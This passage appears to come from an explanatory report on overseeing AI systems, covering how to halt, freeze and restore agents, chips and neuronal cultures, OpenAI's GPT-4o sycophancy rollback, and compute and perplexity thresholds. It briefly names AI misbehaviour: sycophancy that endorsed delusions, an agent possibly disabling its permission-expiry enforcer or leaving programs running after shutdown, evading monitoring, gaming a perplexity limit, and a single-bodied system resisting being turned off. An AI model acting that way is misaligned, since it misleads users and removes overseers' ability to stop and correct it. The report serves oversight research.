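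Preventing escape is easiest with a neuronal culture, because all its actions pass through a digital decoder that the operator can restrict. A digital agent may have dozens of tools, each of which needs its own restrictions. It can also write software, and a program it installed on someone else's computer may keep running after the operator turns the agent off.

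## Pausing the system and restoring an earlier state

Turning a system off can mean several different things. Take an agent that pays a company's invoices and has started to pay a fraudulent supplier. Its overseer may want to:

- halt it, so that it makes no more payments
- freeze it, so that its weights, notes and unfinished tasks stay as they are while someone investigates
- resume it later from exactly the same point
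- restore it to the state it was in before it began to trust the supplier

Halting a system does not always freeze its state. Living neurons, for example, normally keep changing after the equipment stops acting on their signals. Restoring an earlier state is possible only if someone saved it before the fault appeared.

| Substrate | Halt | Freeze | Resume unchanged | Restore an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
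| Ordinary digital chips | yes, for copies the operator controls | yes | yes | yes, from a checkpoint |
| Digital neuromorphic chip | yes | yes, while it has power | yes | yes, from a master file or saved readout |
| Analog chip | yes | weights approximately, circuit voltages no | approximately | approximately |
| Neuronal culture or organoid | yes, by disconnecting the decoder | not shown for trained tissue | not shown | no |

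### Halting one copy and halting all of them

An operator can stop a language model between any two tokens and resume it a minute or a year later. The model's weights don't normally change while it writes, so the operator only needs to save the text so far, the settings for choosing tokens and the state of the random number generator. These fit in a small file.

An agent's task is harder to interrupt than the model itself. If the agent is stopped after taking money out of one account but before paying it into another, the accounts will be wrong. Databases avoid this with transactions, which carry out either all the steps of a change or none of them. Without such protection, the operator must either let the current step finish or repair the damage afterwards. Resuming can also cause problems, because during the pause a price may have changed or a colleague may have finished the job by hand.

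To halt every copy directly, the operator has to know where they all are. Making permission to run expire avoids this requirement. If each copy needs a new signed permission every ten minutes and the operator stops issuing them, every copy still subject to the rule will stop within ten minutes, including any the operator has lost track of. However, a fault in the permission server also stops every copy. The rule has no effect on a copy whose software someone has altered, or on openly released weights running on other people's computers. The program that enforces the rule should also run somewhere the agent can't edit files, or the agent might be able to disable it.

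### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint holds a model's weights at one moment. To run the model, an operator needs little more than the checkpoint, a description of the network's layout, and the table that converts text into tokens.

To continue training from the same point, a developer also needs the state of the optimiser, the program that decides how much to change each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. If each weight and each average takes four bytes, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes 12 terabytes. A compact copy of the weights alone, at one byte each, takes 1 terabyte. The developer should also save the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. Training can continue without them, but it will follow a slightly different path.

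For an agent, the weights are only one of several things to restore.

| Part | In an ordinary checkpoint? | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | load the file |
| Standing instructions | no | load an earlier version |
| Notes and memory | no | load a dated backup |
| Running tasks | no | restart from the last completed step in a log |
| Payments, messages and other effects | no | reverse or compensate for them, where possible |

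Suppose the invoice agent wrote itself a note that the fraudulent supplier was approved. If the operator loads last month's weights and leaves the notes alone, the agent will read the note and pay the supplier again. If the operator also restores last month's notes, the agent loses its record of the honest invoices it has paid since and may pay them twice. The operator therefore has to compare the restored notes with a record the agent doesn't control, such as the bank's.

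### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, and according to VentureBeat (2025), the model even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. The company suspects that several changes together caused the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

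| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration finished, after about 24 hours |

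Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days. Changing the instructions was the quickest fix, and OpenAI believes it removed much of the harm. The company had the old version and controlled all the servers, but replacing the model still took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable during the change. Taking the model offline would presumably have stopped it faster, but would have interrupted everyone using it.

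The instructions may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the reversal and found changes that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's explanation focuses on training. If both the instructions and the training contributed, restoring only the weights would have fixed only part of the problem.

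Restoring the earlier version of GPT‑4o could not undo what people had already done on the flattering version's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 of them made a serious decision because of the model's flattery, that would be 5,000 decisions. The flattering answers also remained in users' conversations, where the restored model would read them if the user continued. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, so notes saved while the flattering version was in use could have kept affecting later answers. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt to correct them.

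Restoring the earlier version also removed the update's intended improvements to memory and its more recent data. The earlier version was not free of sycophancy either, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI describes the restored model only as "more balanced".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the intended ones. Restoring a checkpoint does not change the training process that produced such a model. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

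### Neuromorphic chips with and without power

On a neuromorphic chip, the effect of cutting the power depends on the type of memory. Loihi 2 and NorthPole hold their weights in SRAM, which loses its contents without power. This hardly matters on NorthPole, because the operator can reload a network trained elsewhere. On a Loihi 2 chip that has been learning, a power cut erases everything it has learned since its weights were last read out. To freeze such a chip, the operator has to stop its time steps and leave the power on.

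Memristors and phase-change devices are non-volatile, meaning they keep their conductance without power, apart from some drift. A chip that uses them can therefore be switched off and later resume in roughly the same state. This would help investigators after an accident, because the weights that caused it would still be there. An operator who wanted to be sure of erasing a dangerous skill would prefer volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.

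A spiking network's state also includes the voltages of its neurons and the spikes travelling between them. A digital chip stores these as numbers, which an operator can in principle save along with the weights. On BrainScaleS-2 the voltages are analog, and the operator cannot pause them. The operator can cut off the input and let the circuits settle, but the network will then restart from rest instead of from the point where it stopped. The chip also runs so fast that if an operator takes one second to react, the network goes through the equivalent of almost 17 minutes of biological activity in that time.

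To restore an earlier state, the operator can reprogram the chip from its digital master. This removes everything the chip has learned since the master was made. Suppose a robot has spent six months learning to compensate for a worn joint, and last week also learned to ignore a warning light. Reloading the master would make the robot respond to the light again, but it would also erase what the robot had learned about compensating for the joint.

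Regular snapshots would let the operator go back a week instead of six months. The entire connection memory of a Loihi 2 chip is 16 megabytes, so a year of hourly snapshots takes up only about 140 gigabytes. Snapshots also help the operator find out when a fault began. With 168 snapshots from the past week, the operator can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeat. Eight tests are enough if the fault persisted once it appeared.

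An analog chip trained on its own hardware is easier to restore to an earlier state than to copy onto another chip. The saved settings would produce different connection strengths on another chip, but they will reproduce the earlier strengths on the original chip as long as its devices have not aged much. Someone has to read the settings out accurately beforehand, and rewriting them gradually wears out many kinds of device. This method would not work for a self-assembled nanowire network, because nobody can write a chosen value to each junction.

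### A resting culture keeps changing

An operator can halt a neuronal culture's actions immediately by disconnecting the digital decoder. The neurons keep firing, but their activity has no effect outside the dish. Stopping the stimulation as well doesn't freeze them. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a culture's state can change from one step to the next without any external interaction.

This is an assumption of the model, and the experiment did not measure how fast a resting culture changes. The results do suggest that rest matters, because cultures did better in five episodes of 30 steps, with two-minute rests between them, than in a single episode of 150 steps. But the two arrangements used different cultures, and every short episode began from the same layout, so the rests may not fully explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also wonder whether the late improvement reflects slower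 processes that continue between episodes. They avoid calling these processes memory, and they cannot rule out that effects of earlier stimulation lasted through the rests.

### Organoids that lost a skill in 45 minutes

*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, *Cell Reports*, 2026) provides clearer evidence of what a pause can do. A December 2024 version describes the study's design in detail.

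The researchers grew organoids from mouse stem cells and connected them to a simulated cart with a pole hinged to it. The organoid had to keep the pole upright by moving the cart. Two neurons received pulses that signalled the pole's angle. Each got about one pulse a second when the pole was vertical, and as the pole fell to one side, the rate for one of them rose to almost nine. The difference in firing between two other neurons determined how hard and in which direction the cart moved. An episode ended when the pole tilted 16 degrees.

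A digital program acted as a coach. When an organoid's average over the last 5 episodes was worse than over the last 20, the coach stimulated other neurons for 300 milliseconds. It learned which ones to choose by giving each electrode a value V and updating it after every episode:

V<sub>new</sub> = V + 0.3(R − V)E

R is how long the pole stayed up, and E is larger for electrodes the coach used recently. If V is 10, R is 20 and E is 1, V rises to 13, and the coach becomes more likely to choose that electrode again.

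Training took place in cycles of about 15 minutes. Robbins and colleagues counted a cycle as proficient if at least a tenth of its episodes lasted longer than about 20.5 seconds. The best of their random control programs met this threshold in only 1% of attempts.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| No training signal | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random choice of five electrodes | 68 | 4.4% |
| Coach's choice of two, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
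| Coach's choice of two in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

The early version covers 16 organoids and the data that Robbins (2025) released for the final paper cover 19, but both total 432 cycles. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports a main result of 46% with the coach and 4.5% with random training. That comparison favors the coach because the random cycles came from experiments that switched between conditions. Within those experiments, the results were 22.8% with the coach and 4.4% with random training, which is still a large difference. The random signals also went to five electrodes instead of two, which may explain some of the difference. Replaying the coach's pairs in random order would be a better control.

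UC Santa Cruz reports that the organoids rested for 45 minutes after each cycle, and that their performance then returned to its starting level. An overseer who paused such a system for an hour would lose its training. David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, thinks lasting learning will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions.

Rest returned an organoid's performance to its earlier level but did not restore its untrained state. Robbins and colleagues found that performance rose and fell over several hours, and that the network's behaviour kept changing without any clear direction. After a rest, the organoid was therefore in a new state that happened to produce similar scores.

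The coach's values, by contrast, are ordinary numbers that the program tracked through whole experiments, and an operator could save and reload them exactly. They don't contain the pole-balancing skill, but they might help an operator retrain the organoid faster. Retraining may be the nearest thing to a restore for a skill that takes 15 minutes to teach, but it would presumably be a poor substitute in a capable living system that had taken months to train.

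### Silencing neurons with drugs or cold

Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops neurons from firing by blocking the channels they need to produce spikes. Firing usually returns once technicians wash the drug out. But after a day or two without activity, cortical neurons in a dish typically strengthen their incoming connections, so the network is more excitable when the drug is gone. A drug such as APV would not prevent all such adjustments, because it blocks only one of the routes by which connections change.

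Cold slows nearly everything in the cell at once. Biological reactions typically become two to three times slower for every 10 °C. If the factor is Q, cooling by ΔT degrees slows them by

Q<sup>ΔT/10</sup>

If biological processes slow by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C of cooling (a Q10 of 2.5), cooling a culture from 37 to 7 °C slows it about 16-fold, so a day in the cold is equivalent to about an hour and a half at body temperature. However, different processes slow by different amounts, and a long stay in the cold can upset the balance between them and injure the cells.

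Whole brains tolerate cold well. Surgeons sometimes cool patients deeply so they can stop the circulation for a short time, and the brain's activity starts again afterwards. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba put mice into artificial hibernation. Firing rates fell by about 70% and more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus disappeared, yet the mice kept long-term memories. The researchers conclude that retention depends on where a memory's synapses are, not on how strong each one is. If this also holds for cultures, a lasting skill might survive a long period without activity. The skill of the pole-balancing organoids evidently had no such durable basis.

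### Freezing neural tissue

To stop all change, the tissue has to become solid. Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals, which break connections between neurons. Vitrification avoids this by replacing much of the water with protective chemicals and cooling the tissue so fast that it turns into glass.

German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, applied the method to slices of adult mouse brain about a third of a millimetre thick:

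1. They moved each slice through ten baths, mostly of increasing strength, until the protective mixture made up 59% of the solution.
2. They cooled it on a block of copper at −196 °C, at roughly 130 degrees a second.
3. They stored it for between ten minutes and seven days.
4. They warmed it at about 80 degrees a second and washed the chemicals out in stages.

The neurons fired again and sent each other signals. The researchers then tested long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of a connection after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. In one pathway, responses in the vitrified slices rose to 138% of their original size, compared with 158% in fresh slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but with seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the test could easily have missed a real reduction. In a second pathway, the vitrified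 slices showed the larger increase.

The tissue had changed. It used about a quarter less oxygen at rest, and one type of neuron needed a stronger current to fire. The slices were usable for only 10 to 15 hours, which is normal for this kind of slice, so longer-term damage would not have shown up. When German and colleagues vitrified whole brains inside the skull, only one attempt in three produced tissue they could test.

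The experiment shows that connections can still change after vitrification, but not that they keep their earlier strengths, because the researchers induced the potentiation after rewarming. They found a normal balance between excitation and inhibition and argue that a harmful distortion of connection strengths is therefore unlikely. But this balance is an average. If one connection weakened from 3 to 1 and another strengthened from 1 to 3, the average would stay at 2, but whatever the difference between them encoded would be lost. A direct test would be to train several cultures, vitrify them, and see whether they still outperform untrained cultures that were also vitrified.

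In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues (2026) worked with tissue closer to that of a living neural computer. They vitrified human organoids on day 20 of growth, at about 0.4 millimetres across, and rewarmed them a day later. By day 90 the organoids had the same size and mix of cells as others that were never vitrified, and in the following weeks their electrical activity was similar too. The networks producing that activity had largely developed after rewarming, so the result gives little evidence about whether an existing network would survive. A single batch stored for more than a year ended up smaller, with more dying cells.

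These methods would also have to work on neurons attached to electrodes, whereas both teams vitrified loose tissue. A short-lived skill might fade while the tissue was still in the baths.

Even perfect vitrification would only pause a culture, because it preserves the culture itself rather than a copy. After reviving the culture and running it for another month, the operator couldn't return it to the stored state. A digital checkpoint is a copy, so the original can keep running and the operator can load the file as often as necessary. Storing sibling cultures at different stages of training would provide rough substitutes for checkpoints, but each sibling would have its own wiring.

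### Ending life support

Switching off a culture's life support will certainly stop it for good, but the cells may stay active for a while before they die, and it destroys whatever they have learned. So in an emergency it is better to disconnect the decoder first.

Whether people may end a living system at will depends partly on whether it can feel anything. The case against feeling in current organoids is that they lack almost everything usually associated with it. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the pole-balancing study, told UC Santa Cruz that the tissue has no sensory experience, body or goals. Learning to balance a pole is weak evidence of feeling, since simple digital programs learn it too.

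The case for caution is that organoids are becoming more complex and there is no agreed test for feeling in tissue that cannot report it. Haussler expects that organoids will need additional brain regions for lasting learning, and adding them would also make the tissue more like an animal's brain. He warns that replacing computers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human.

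The first case is much stronger for present cultures, and ending one seems acceptable under ordinary laboratory rules. If a future system might be able to suffer, the objection to killing it could also apply to repeated silencing, stressful stimulation, long confinement without input, and keeping it alive in a bad state. An overseer would then have fewer permissible ways to test and correct it.

Disconnecting the decoder does not directly harm the tissue, so people need not delay an urgent halt because of moral doubts. They can investigate before deciding whether to continue life support. At 22.7 watts, a CL1 would use about 98 kilowatt-hours to keep a culture alive for six months.

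## Applying rules written for digital systems

The operator of an intelligent system also has legal duties, and lawmakers wrote most AI rules with digital models in mind. Many of these rules depend on what a system is for. In the European Union, for example, a system that screens job applicants counts as high-risk whatever it runs on. Other rules refer to features of digital models, such as the number of operations used to train them, and are harder to apply to a chip that learns by itself or to a dish of neurons.

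Kashif and colleagues find three assumptions in current rules:

- a model that takes more operations to train is more capable and more dangerous
- the weights stay fixed, so an auditor can inspect them and the findings remain valid
- training is separate from use, so a developer can document the data the model learned from

They argue that neuromorphic systems break all three. Event-driven chips may need far fewer operations for the same task, and on-chip learning changes the weights after the audit. A device that learns from its surroundings may also take in people's data without their consent, and nobody has a list of what it has learned from.

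### Thresholds on training

The thresholds count the total number of operations in training, abbreviated FLOP when they are floating-point operations. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and describes the speed of a machine. A cluster that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second reaches a total of 10<sup>25</sup> in a million seconds, or about 12 days. For a language model with N weights that learns from D tokens, engineers usually estimate the total as

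C ≈ 6ND

A model with 100 billion weights therefore reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations | applies since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations | took effect in January 2026 |
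| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | start date of January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations | revoked in January 2025 |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | none | never passed |

Kashif and colleagues list the US executive order on AI and the Canadian AI bill as binding law, but neither is in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The bill had lapsed two weeks earlier, when the government ended the session of Parliament. Kashif and colleagues also cite a January 2025 export rule for AI chips, which the US Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. The American risk management framework they discuss is voluntary. Of the rules they examine closely, only the EU AI Act imposes legal duties.

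Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it, using criteria such as the number of weights, benchmark results and number of users. A capable neuromorphic model that uses few operations would therefore not automatically be exempt from these duties.

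The wording of the thresholds matters for unusual hardware. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California's law also counts integer operations, which many neuromorphic chips use. An introductory passage of the EU Act also limits the count to computation done before a model's release. California includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, but only those the developer makes. If a chip kept learning while a customer used it, that learning would probably not count under either law.

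*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute thresholds because regulators can measure operations objectively and act before a dangerous model exists. Tests for dangerous abilities can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. A fixed threshold goes out of date, however, because better training methods reduce the number of operations a given ability requires. The paper suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. The European Commission can already change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. The same approach could work for a new kind of chip if someone can count its operations.

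### Where the neuromorphic argument holds

Kashif and colleagues' main example, IBM's NorthPole, is a poor one. In the test they describe, the chip ran a language model with 3 billion weights that had been trained elsewhere. The thresholds apply to the number of operations used in training, which doesn't depend on the chip that runs the model afterwards. The model is also so small that training it on even 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 2% of the EU threshold.

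The model's operations in use are also easy to count. A language model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so this one performs about 6 billion per token. NorthPole carries them out as 4-bit integer arithmetic, which saves energy but does not reduce their number. Kashif and colleagues also cite the NorthPole test to support their claim that neuromorphic systems learn continuously, although the model's weights stayed fixed throughout the test.

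The argument is stronger for a Loihi 2 chip that learns while in use. If all 120 million of its connections are in use and evenly spread, and 1% of its neurons fire in a given step, the chip handles only about 1.2 million connections. A regulator could count the connections handled, but the total would not be comparable to one for an ordinary processor. An auditor can still read the weights as exact numbers, but the reading soon goes out of date because the chip keeps learning.

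All three objections apply to an analog chip trained on its own hardware, because its physics does the multiplication, its weights are hard to measure, and its training may never end. The table shows how far each assumption holds for each kind of system.

| System | Training operations countable? | Weights open to inspection? | Training separate from use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model with fixed weights | yes | yes | yes |
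| Digital model that keeps learning | yes | yes, but they change | no |
| NorthPole with a model trained elsewhere | yes | yes | yes |
| Loihi 2 learning on the chip | yes, but not comparable | yes, but they change | no |
| Analog chip loaded from a file | yes | file exactly, chip approximately | yes |
| Analog chip that learned by itself | no agreed method | approximately, with much work | no |
| Neuronal culture | no | no | no |

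The second row shows that learning during use is a problem for digital systems too. If a company updates a model every night from its users' conversations, each update makes the previous audit out of date and blurs the line between training and use. The company can at least save a checkpoint before each update and test the new version before releasing it.

The EU Act allows for continued learning more than Kashif and colleagues suggest. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after release. If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15 requires its developers to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later learning. Under Article 43, a developer can describe in advance how such a system may change, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment. The technical documentation covers the system's design, general logic, data and tests, but the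 Act does not require the weights to stay fixed.

Specifying in advance how much a chip may change is hard. A developer could promise that no more than 1% of the weights will change in a month, and prove it with the weight-change ratio that Kashif and colleagues propose. But an important change can occur even when the ratio is low, so the developer should also promise to repeat a fixed set of tests.

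Kashif and colleagues recommend classifying systems by whether their weights are static, keep learning or depend on analog states. This classification is more useful than a separate rule for all neuromorphic hardware, which would treat NorthPole like an analog chip that learns by itself. They also suggest building protected audit logs into the hardware. A log of weight changes would help an auditor most on chips without a master file.

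### Rules that reach living neurons

Zhou and colleagues explain in their study of the CL1 that nobody can count the operations of a neuronal culture. Neurons work through analog, random and chemical processes instead of arithmetic, and neuroscientists do not know exactly how they compute. Zhou and colleagues expect researchers will eventually be able to quantify the processing capacity of cultures, but not with floating-point measures.

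By one estimate, the human brain can perform about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a baby's brain would pass the EU threshold before the age of four months. A culture of 200,000 neurons, scaled by neuron count, would perform about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in six months, roughly 1/270,000 of the threshold. Neither result measures what the baby or the culture can do, and other estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude.

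Rules that depend on what a system is used for may still apply. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission says that an AI system under the EU AI Act can include biological or organic systems if they provide computational capacity. An employer in the EU that screened job applicants with a living neural computer would therefore probably have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. One of these is that a person must be able to stop the system safely, and disconnecting the decoder might be enough to meet it.

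Other rules apply because the cells come from people. Zhou and colleagues grew their neurons from two human stem-cell lines and placed some of them on human astrocytes from a commercial supplier. A careful operator would want consent records for both the stem-cell lines and the astrocytes. Federally funded researchers in the United States normally need a donor's consent to use identifiable tissue, and the consent form should mention any possible commercial use. A donor who agreed to medical research may not have expected their cells to be used for detecting fraud in a data centre.

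These protections have gaps. Britain's Human Tissue Act covers a donor's skin sample but not neurons grown from it, because the Act excludes material created outside the body. Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act defines the research it covers partly by medical purpose, so it may not cover commercial computing on the Singapore rack.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that many universities and funders follow. The 2021 edition exempts most organoid research from specialised ethical review, because there was no evidence that neural organoids could feel pain or were conscious. The society asks researchers to watch for new ethical issues as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together.

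Consent and stem-cell rules protect donors and limit experiments with their cells. They do not cover how capable a culture is or whether anyone can control it, so a laboratory could follow them fully without knowing why its culture makes a particular decision.

### Energy and text prediction as measures of ability

If the number of operations is a poor measure of a system's ability, regulators need another one. Kashif and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers of chips for local devices to publish the energy needed for one output on a standard test. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, while a graphics processor of similar accuracy uses 10 to 30 millijoules. Since the two systems use such different amounts of energy to do the same task about equally well, energy use does not measure ability.

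Energy is even less informative for a living system. In Schottlender and colleagues' digit experiment, a culture took about three hours to classify 1,000 pictures. At the CL1's median power of 22.7 watts, that is about 245 joules per picture, roughly 100 million times the figure for Loihi 2. That power includes life support, which the unit needs even when the culture is doing no useful work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity as a shared measure. If a model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position i of a text with n tokens, then

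L = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

perplexity = 2<sup>L</sup>

L is called the loss. For example, if a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he does not say where the first limit should be. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be losses, not perplexities, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1.

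Loss per token is difficult to compare across laboratories because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 400 bits, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are then 4 and 5 bits. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

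Larsen and colleagues worry more about manipulation. A developer could build a very capable model that gives any token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones might go unnoticed. The researchers still support a limit as one part of a wider agreement, because it would slow development and could be improved later.

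In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

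*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. According to the same report, Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

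Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with published weights and the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best published models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, because companies would move researchers and computing power to the stages without a limit.

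Text prediction works well as a measure for a digital neuromorphic chip that runs a language model. For an analog chip, it is less clear which version of the model to test. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulation, analog errors left Phi-4 little better than guessing, and they would presumably worsen its perplexity too. A developer could then stay within a limit on the noisy chip while keeping a model file that exceeded the limit on a digital chip. The limit should therefore apply to the file as well as the chip. If a chip has learned by itself and has no file, an auditor would have to test the chip and repeat the test as it changed.

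Text prediction is a nearly useless measure of how capable a living system is. No cell culture can predict text, so all of them would get the worst possible score, whether or not they had learned to play Pong. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token. By extrapolation, a living system could become very capable at controlling a robot and still fall far below any limit on text prediction.

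凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These depend on what a system can do, so they could in principle apply to any substrate. But the usual tests of overall ability are mostly written questions and programming tasks, and every present cell culture would score zero on them. A useful test for a living system would have to start with tasks it can perform, such as steering or recognising patterns, and get harder as the system improved.

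## Judging whether a system that cannot be copied is safer

An overseer who cannot measure how capable a system is may still hope that its physical form limits the harm it can do. Nobody can copy a trained neuronal culture, so it cannot spread across a data centre. But its overseer also cannot test a duplicate or restore a backup. Writers disagree about which matters more, and some think neither matters much. No highly capable system of this kind exists, so all their arguments are extrapolations.

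### The argument that it is safer

The case for safety depends on what copying adds to a system's power:

1. A system that people can copy can run in many places, pool what its copies learn, and survive the loss of any one machine.
2. A system that nobody can copy has one body, and what it has learned is lost when that body fails.
3. The body needs power, and living tissue also needs food and warmth, all of which people can withhold.
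4. An overseer can therefore limit and stop such a system more easily.

The first premise comes from Hinton, who adds that digital systems can learn by backpropagation. This method calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. The second premise comes from Ororbia and Friston, who compare the failure of a mortal computer to the death of an organism but do not present this as a safety benefit. They argue that human-level AI may require mortal computation.

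Hinton's reasoning gives less support than it seems to for the argument that a system that cannot be copied is safer. In his account, copying makes digital systems dangerous mainly because it makes them capable. A system that nobody could copy would be safer because it would learn more slowly, and it would lose that advantage if it became as capable as digital systems in some other way.

A single body does have a practical benefit, because it gives an overseer one particular machine to unplug. This follows from a distinction in Shiller's (2026) *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*. Different parts of a language model's answer may run on different processors that also serve other users, whereas a brain's circuits work for one mind only. Shiller calls this kind of dedication "enbrainment" and is mainly interested in what it means for consciousness and personal identity.

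Systems that cannot be copied can still multiply by training new ones. Suppose each trained device trains one new device every six months by having the new device imitate its outputs. One device would become about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) after ten years, if someone built the hardware. A digital model could reach a million copies as soon as enough processors were available. Having to train each device separately would therefore give overseers more time, but it would not permanently limit the number of systems.

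The need for upkeep is a better safeguard with living tissue than with chips, because a culture dies without fresh fluid, while a memristor chip keeps its weights without power. Digital models need electricity to run, but an operator can move the file to another building if one loses its supply.

A capable system with only one body might also have a stronger reason to resist being turned off. A digital model loses little when an operator stops one of its copies, but a system with no copies would lose any chance of achieving its goals. Relatedly, Hinton suggests that digital minds should be less susceptible to religion and wars, partly because they are immortal.

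### The argument that it is less safe

The opposing argument is that overseers control a system by studying and correcting it, and both are harder without copies. Rare faults take longer to find, there may be no earlier version to restore, and the systems that are hardest to copy also tend to be hard to look inside.

The LessWrong post *Hinton* (2023), by the user the gears to ascension, started a discussion of Hinton's idea. A commenter called nicky described a mortal computer as an "opaque black-box" that might not do what its owner wanted, and struggled to think of any use that an ordinary model would not serve better. The gears to ascension replied that people might be able to make a near copy by scanning the hardware and training the copy to imitate the original. This would help with chips, but an overseer still could not assume that the near copy had the same rare faults.

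Rager and Webster make a more detailed case about self-assembled nanowire networks, whose random wiring makes them hard to explain. Researchers make them by putting a drop of liquid containing nanowires on an insulating surface. This needs no cleanroom or high-precision printing, so it could become cheap. If hobbyists could one day buy kits, governments would struggle to monitor who was building what.

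Such networks would be impossible to copy exactly but easy to produce in large numbers, so a system that cannot be copied would not necessarily remain rare. Each device would also need its own tests.

Rager and Webster are also concerned that networks with long-term memory might improve themselves in ways their makers did not intend. They consider this less likely with current networks, whose memory is mostly short-term. They answer four objections to their case:

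| Objection | Rager and Webster's reply |
|---|---|
| The hardware is developing too slowly to affect advanced AI | They knew of no published forecast that settles this |
| Ordinary computers may be able to simulate it, so existing safety research would apply | Large physical systems are often infeasible to simulate, and even a perfect simulation would need new methods of explanation |
| Experiments do not yet support the idea that the networks can usefully reorganise themselves | Progress is highly uncertain, and experts should assess the costs and benefits of working on it now |
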